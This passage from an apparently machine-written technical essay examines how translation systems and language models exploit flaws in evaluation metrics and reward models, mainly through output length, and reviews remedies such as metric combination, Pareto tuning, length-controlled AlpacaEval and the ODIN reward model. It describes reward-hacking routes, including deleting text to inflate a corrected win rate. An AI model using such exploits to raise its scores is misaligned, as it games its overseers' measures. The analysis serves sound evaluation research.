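Trimming and filler both lower the balanced Fmean, but the guesses raise it. An extra word raises the score if its chance of matching is above 35%, and three of the six guessed words match. A developer who tested only filler would wrongly conclude that the balanced score is safe. BLEU is partly protected because it also scores longer sequences, and the guesses lower its two-word precision from 4/9 to 6/15.

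The same test works for a learned metric, which has no formula to inspect, if the developer averages the results over many sentences. But it covers only the edits that someone thought to try, and padding and trimming would not have uncovered the hotel review that scored so well on BLEURT. A metric can also fail the test without a system exploiting the flaw. When Song and colleagues removed BLEU's clipping, the output did not fill up with common words.

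### When a second metric misses the problem

A second metric can expose an exploit only if the exploit doesn't also raise that metric's score. On weblogs, the system that Denkowski and Lavie tuned to METEOR's ranking version scored 42.75 on the older METEOR 1.2, against 41.86 for the BLEU-tuned system. A developer who checked only METEOR 1.2 would have recorded an improvement, even though BLEU and TER both got clearly worse.

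Learned metrics have a similar problem because developers train them on similar data. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared interfering metrics with human ratings. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used one metric at a time to choose among them. The table compares the results of choosing with MetricX to those of greedy decoding, averaged over 14 language pairs.

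| Evaluation metric | Greedy | Chosen with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

Scores improved on all three learned metrics but fell sharply on the two that match words or characters. Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen with a single metric were not generally better than those from greedy decoding, and for Chinese–English the ones chosen with MetricX were significantly worse.

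In one Chinese sentence, a seller answers that an item has not shipped yet. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have it in stock. One possible reason is that MetricX compared each candidate only with the other samples, not with the source, so a candidate could score higher for a mistake that several samples shared.

Kovacs and colleagues got better results by ranking the samples separately under several metrics and choosing the sample with the best average rank. Human raters scored their best combination significantly higher than greedy decoding. They suggest that different metrics give high scores to different bad translations, so averaging the ranks leaves fewer errors.

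Pombal and colleagues found the same split between metrics. Using COMET to choose among 20 English–Chinese translations raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 and lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. Scores on related learned metrics such as CometKiwi also rose. For about 63% of sentences, COMET and chrF still gave the same translation the higher score. The distortion was weaker when the researchers used a metric only to select training data, and the resulting system scored higher on most metrics.

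A large drop in chrF is a good reason to look at the output, but chrF alone is a poor basis for ranking systems. In WMT's 2024 evaluation, a system that chose its translations with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not with human judges. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's comparisons of that system with its rivals matched people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, even though the system had used it to choose translations, and chrF scored 0.596.

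They also tried to correct the inflated scores by learning to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations that nobody had optimised on COMET, and then replacing the suspect system's COMET scores with the predictions. With the main set of metrics, agreement barely changed overall (0.8278 against 0.8277) and rose from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. Overall agreement rose to 0.866 when they used only metrics that need a reference and learned from all the other systems. Neither paper reports output lengths, so the evidence concerns metric bias in general.

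### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What must hold for it to work |
|---|---|
| Change the metric's formula | Developers can see which term causes the bias |
| Combine several metrics | An exploit of one lowers another |
| Choose a metric by tuning with it | The test system behaves like the developer's own |
| Adjust scores for length afterwards | Length and quality affect the score separately |
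| Train a reward model to ignore length | Other features carry enough information about quality |
| Limit the length | Developers know the acceptable range beforehand |

Balanced METEOR and the repairs to BLEU+1 changed the metric's formula. Developers can't do this with a learned metric, but they can add a term to the reward, as Liu and colleagues did with word alignment.

### Tuning to several metrics

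The simplest way to combine metrics is to add them with fixed weights. Denkowski and Lavie tuned their Urdu–English system to an equal mix of TER and BLEU, and it scored higher on BLEU than the system tuned to BLEU alone (26.25 against 23.67 on newswire).

A weighted sum of metrics can miss good compromises. Suppose a long translation scores 0.9 on one metric and 0.1 on another, a short one scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third of normal length scores 0.4 on both. With equal weights, the first two average 0.5 and the third averages 0.4. Any other weighting raises one of the first two above 0.5 and leaves the third at 0.4, so the translation of normal length never scores highest.

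*Learning to Translate with Multiple Objectives* (Duh, Sudoh and colleagues, 2012) uses Pareto optimality instead of fixed weights. One translation dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier contains the translations that no other translation dominates, including all three in the example.

Their version of PRO gives each hypothesis on the frontier a label of 1 and every other hypothesis the average of its metric scores. It then learns to rank hypotheses by these labels and returns all the weight settings that no other setting dominates. The developer chooses one after seeing the scores.

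They tested the method on English–Japanese scientific abstracts with BLEU and RIBES, which measures word order, and on Chinese–English text with BLEU and TER. They ran the Pareto method and the weighted sum five times each, with 20 rounds per run, and the Pareto method produced the better frontier in both tests. It also reached a higher RIBES score than tuning to RIBES alone, about 0.685 against 0.68, because the single-metric search got stuck after three rounds.

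The gains were small, and Duh and colleagues report scores only on the tuning data, with no human ratings or output lengths. The method can also reward length exploits. If a padded translation has the highest score on one metric, no other translation can dominate it, so it gets the top label however badly it scores on the others. Duh and colleagues suggest limiting such sacrifices by replacing the second metric with a mixture, such as three parts BLEU to one part RIBES.

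### Choosing a metric by tuning with it

WMT's invitation-only tuning task of 2011 tested metrics as tuning targets. *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) reports that every team started from the same Urdu–English system, tuning set and version of MERT, and that people compared the translations of 883 test sentences. The table gives the share of comparisons that each tuned system won or tied, and the share it won outright.

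| Tuned to | Won or tied | Won |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, four references | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| BLEU, one reference | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| METEOR, balanced version | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| CDER | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| SemPOS/BLEU | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| DCP | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| TESLA-F | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| ROSE | 0.05 | 0.00 |

No metric clearly beat BLEU. In direct comparisons, judges preferred the METEOR-tuned version 11% of the time and the BLEU-tuned version 9%, and called the rest ties. The ROSE-tuned system was the one obvious failure, producing "overly-long and erroneous output". The organisers thought a programming error might be the cause, so this is weak evidence about the metric itself.

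Judges declared a tie in 47% of comparisons between systems, up from 21% for European languages in the main evaluation. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to tell one bad translation from another. The designers of TESLA repeated the experiment with three European language pairs, and judges did notice a difference between systems tuned to TESLA and those tuned to BLEU.

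WMT repeated the exercise in 2015 and 2016. WMT's *Shared Task* (2015) supplied complete systems for English–Czech and Czech–English, and human judges again ranked the output. Teams submitted four sets of weights for English–Czech and six for Czech–English, alongside three baselines tuned to BLEU. Teams could change the optimiser as well as the metric, so beating the baselines would not by itself show that a metric was a better target than BLEU.

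### Adjusting an evaluation for length

AlpacaEval compares a language model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A model's win rate depends heavily on the length of its answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

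They corrected for this by fitting the judge's choices with a regression:

P(win) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(d / s) + I)

Here M measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the term I adjusts for each instruction's difficulty. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is s, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts little more than a large one. Setting d to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

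Suppose M and I add up to −0.4, φ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, it is 40%.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. One concise version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, and several open models with long answers fell eight. Agreement with Chatbot Arena improved from 0.94 to 0.98, but this is based on 38 models and could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

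The formula treats length as separate from quality, which isn't always right. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary step, the regression may attribute part of the answer's advantage to length and remove that part from the score. Researchers have nonetheless adopted length-corrected win rates, and Xiao and colleagues used them to evaluate their DPO models.

### Separating length from quality in the reward

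An adjustment to an evaluation doesn't change what a model learns. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two outputs, one for quality (Q) and one for length (V). The sum Q + V has to predict people's choices, and training also minimises

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of V with length

This pushes information about length into V. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The researchers then discard V and train the language model on Q alone.

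On a public set of conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some bias towards longer answers remained. When people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. One possible reason is that training measures the correlation across answers to different questions, so it can reach zero while the model still favours the longer of two answers to the same question.

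Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward and compared answers of similar average length, so that a judge's preference for longer answers would not decide the result. GPT-4 rated the model above versions trained with an ordinary reward, even those with a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight students who rated answers to 60 prompts at each length also preferred it. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same or rose slightly.

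Later results suggest that such corrections can go too far. In 2026, Fein and colleagues found that several other reward models whose developers had removed the preference for length scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

### Does closing one exploit open another?

A correction for a length exploit may have a flaw of its own, or the optimiser may start to exploit another flaw that was already in the score.

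The AlpacaEval correction could also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ lowered this only to 12.2%. They ran the same attack on two simpler corrections.

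| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with requested length | Gain from truncation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Win rate divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average over longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Every correction made it harder to raise the score by writing more, but easier to raise it by deleting text. Raising the score by deletion requires someone to choose which answers to cut, so ordinary training is unlikely to find this method by accident.

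With the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested, the model wrote less but became overconfident, probably because the reward model already overvalued a confident tone. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues rewarded word alignment, they had to stop their system from copying source words.

Some repairs had no such side effect. Capping the length difference within PRO's training pairs removed the monsters with almost no downside, and balanced METEOR did better than the ranking version on both BLEU and TER. These systems had few weights and could only recombine phrases, so they had fewer other ways to exploit a metric than a language model has. A repair doesn't always lead to a new exploit, but developers should test for one after each repair.

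### When to set a hard limit

A hard limit on length works best when the score is unreliable far from normal lengths and the source text indicates what length is normal, as with the length check that He and colleagues used. A corrected score would instead have to rate very long or very short output accurately after training on few examples of either. A system also can't make up for breaking a hard limit by scoring better elsewhere.

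In the quadratic model from the previous section, a bonus of 0.05 per word and a weak penalty of 0.001 led the system to write 25 words too many and lose 6.25 units of quality. A limit of five extra words would reduce the loss to 0.25, but the system would still write up to the limit because the score rewards every added word. If the proxy's penalty were 0.01, the system would stop at 2.5 extra words and the limit would have no effect. Padding that stays within the limit has to be corrected by improving the score.

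A length limit does harm when a good translation has to exceed it. If the best translation of a sentence needs eight words more than the limit allows, the loss in the same model is 0.64, more than ten times the 0.0625 lost to moderate padding. Limits based on a length ratio are especially risky for short text. The German word "Krankenversicherungskarte" becomes "health insurance card" in English, a ratio of 3, which would be far too high for a whole paragraph. Allowing a few extra words on top of the ratio prevents the problem.

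For open-ended answers, the acceptable range of lengths is much wider and depends on the question. A limit low enough to prevent padding could cut off a proof, and one high enough for the proof would allow a page of padding in reply to a yes-or-no question.
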